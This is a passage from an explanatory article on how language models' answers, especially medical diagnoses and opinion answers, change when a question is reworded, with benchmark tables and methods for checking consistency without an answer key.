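| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 7% | 30% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 15% | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10% | 12% | 28% | 32% |
| MedQwen 2.5 7B (medical) | 10% | 13% | 30% | 32% |

Extra medical training did not reliably make models more stable. Putting the question in a different form and replacing clinical language with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Expanding abbreviations usually had less effect.

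A low rate of change can be misleading. Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MedQA had the lowest share of questions answered correctly under some wordings but not others, at 15 percent. But it answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly, so much of its apparent stability probably came from being wrong every time.

The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Alkaeed and colleagues ran them in a compressed form that stores numbers less precisely. Compression had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, although they describe its effect as small. It raised the share of rewordings that changed the model's answer from 3 to 7 percent, and the share of questions it got right under only some wordings from 12 to 20 percent. The models could not reason before answering, so the results are only weak evidence about current systems that can.

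#### Whether the new diagnosis could be legitimate

Each question in this benchmark asks for the single best option, so two different diagnoses can't both be correct if the answer key is sound. A model that changes its diagnosis when a question is reworded is therefore wrong under at least one of the wordings.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example of such an error. A model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, increasing breathlessness, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the sentence structure was changed, the model instead diagnosed pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs. Pulmonary edema can also cause breathlessness and wheezing, but the smoking history and barrel chest point clearly to the original diagnosis.

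Real cases often have no answer key. If the description mentioned only breathlessness and wheezing, either diagnosis might be reasonable, and two doctors could choose differently. But a faithful rewording doesn't change the facts or how strongly they support each diagnosis, so a model shouldn't switch from one to the other because of it, even though both may be legitimate.

A switch may also look more serious than it is, because a test that records only the top choice counts a new diagnosis even when two conditions were nearly tied. Asking for a ranked list with probabilities would help. If the same two conditions swap ranks, the model has treated the case as uncertain throughout, and the main problem is reporting only one of them. If a new condition appears at the top and the old one disappears from the list, the instability is much more worrying.

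### Checks that don't need an answer key

#### Agreement among formats

An experimenter can ask for the same opinion in several ways, such as by reversing the options, requesting a free-text answer, or replacing the proposition with its opposite. Asking about the opposite proposition is especially useful because it reveals a general preference for "yes" or "no". The table shows how to interpret a model's answers to both of Rugg's questions.

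| Forbid the speeches? | Allow the speeches? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A consistent view against the speeches |
| No | Yes | A consistent view in favor of permitting them |
| No | No | A preference for "no", or a view that "allow" implies approval |
| Yes | Yes | A preference for "yes", or instability |

Agreement should be counted separately for each question, since an average can hide reversals. Free-text answers also have to be sorted into "for" and "against". An LLM judge usually does this, and its verdicts may depend on its own prompt. Röttger and colleagues compared their judge's labels with people's labels for 200 replies and found that they matched almost perfectly.

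#### Response to a change that ought to matter

A model that gives the same answer regardless of the question will pass every test of agreement. To detect this, the experimenter can change something important and see whether the answer changes, as in the negative controls for rewordings. In a question about euthanasia, they might remove the patient's consent. In the lung case, they might replace the smoking history and barrel chest with signs of heart failure.

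The reasoning behind this check, given by Lin, is that a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A personality or values test that works for people may not meet this requirement when given to a model, even if the model's answers are perfectly consistent.

In a related test, Moore and colleagues added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions designed to measure that value, and compared the effect with that of adding unrelated ones. The unrelated values generally influenced the answers more. This shows that a model can be consistent across rewordings without responding sensibly to a change in content. It doesn't prove that the models ignore relevant considerations, because a single added word is a vague instruction.

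#### Stability of the stated reasons

When an answer changes, the reasons the model gives can help explain why. Suppose a model is asked whether to forbid certain speeches and says no because of civil liberties, but when asked whether to allow them, says no because they might weaken democracy. Each wording may have prompted a different consideration, which would be a framing effect. If the model gives the same reasons for opposite conclusions, the case may be close to a tie. If it supports one answer with a fact that isn't in the question, that answer deserves little trust.

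In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators' reasons helped to separate errors from real disagreement. A model's reasons are weaker evidence, because it can produce a plausible defense of either answer after giving it. An experimenter can test a reason by removing the fact it relies on. If the model gives a barrel chest as the deciding factor in its diagnosis, but produces the same diagnosis with equal confidence when that detail is missing, the stated reason probably had little influence.

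#### Comparison with the spread of human answers

Variation in a model's answers is easier to excuse when people disagree about the question than when nearly everyone agrees. If 95 percent of doctors would choose the same treatment, a model that alternates between two treatments is probably unreliable. If doctors are evenly divided, both treatments may be reasonable, but the model's choice still should not depend on the punctuation of the prompt.

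Matching the spread of human answers is not enough either. Suppose 60 percent of people oppose a policy and 40 percent support it, and most would give the same answer tomorrow. A model that opposes it in 60 percent of runs has the same distribution, but unlike most of those people, it changes its answer from run to run. Tjuatja and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-3.5 matched the spread of American survey answers about equally well but reacted very differently to changes in wording.

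The comparison therefore requires measuring both how far people differ from one another and how often the same person changes their answer when the wording changes. Most surveys measure only the first, because they ask each person one version of a question. Moore and colleagues measured the second by giving 81 people every rewording of a question, but people who see all the versions together may notice the repetition and try to be consistent. Spacing the versions out over several weeks would reduce this problem, although some people might change their minds in the meantime.
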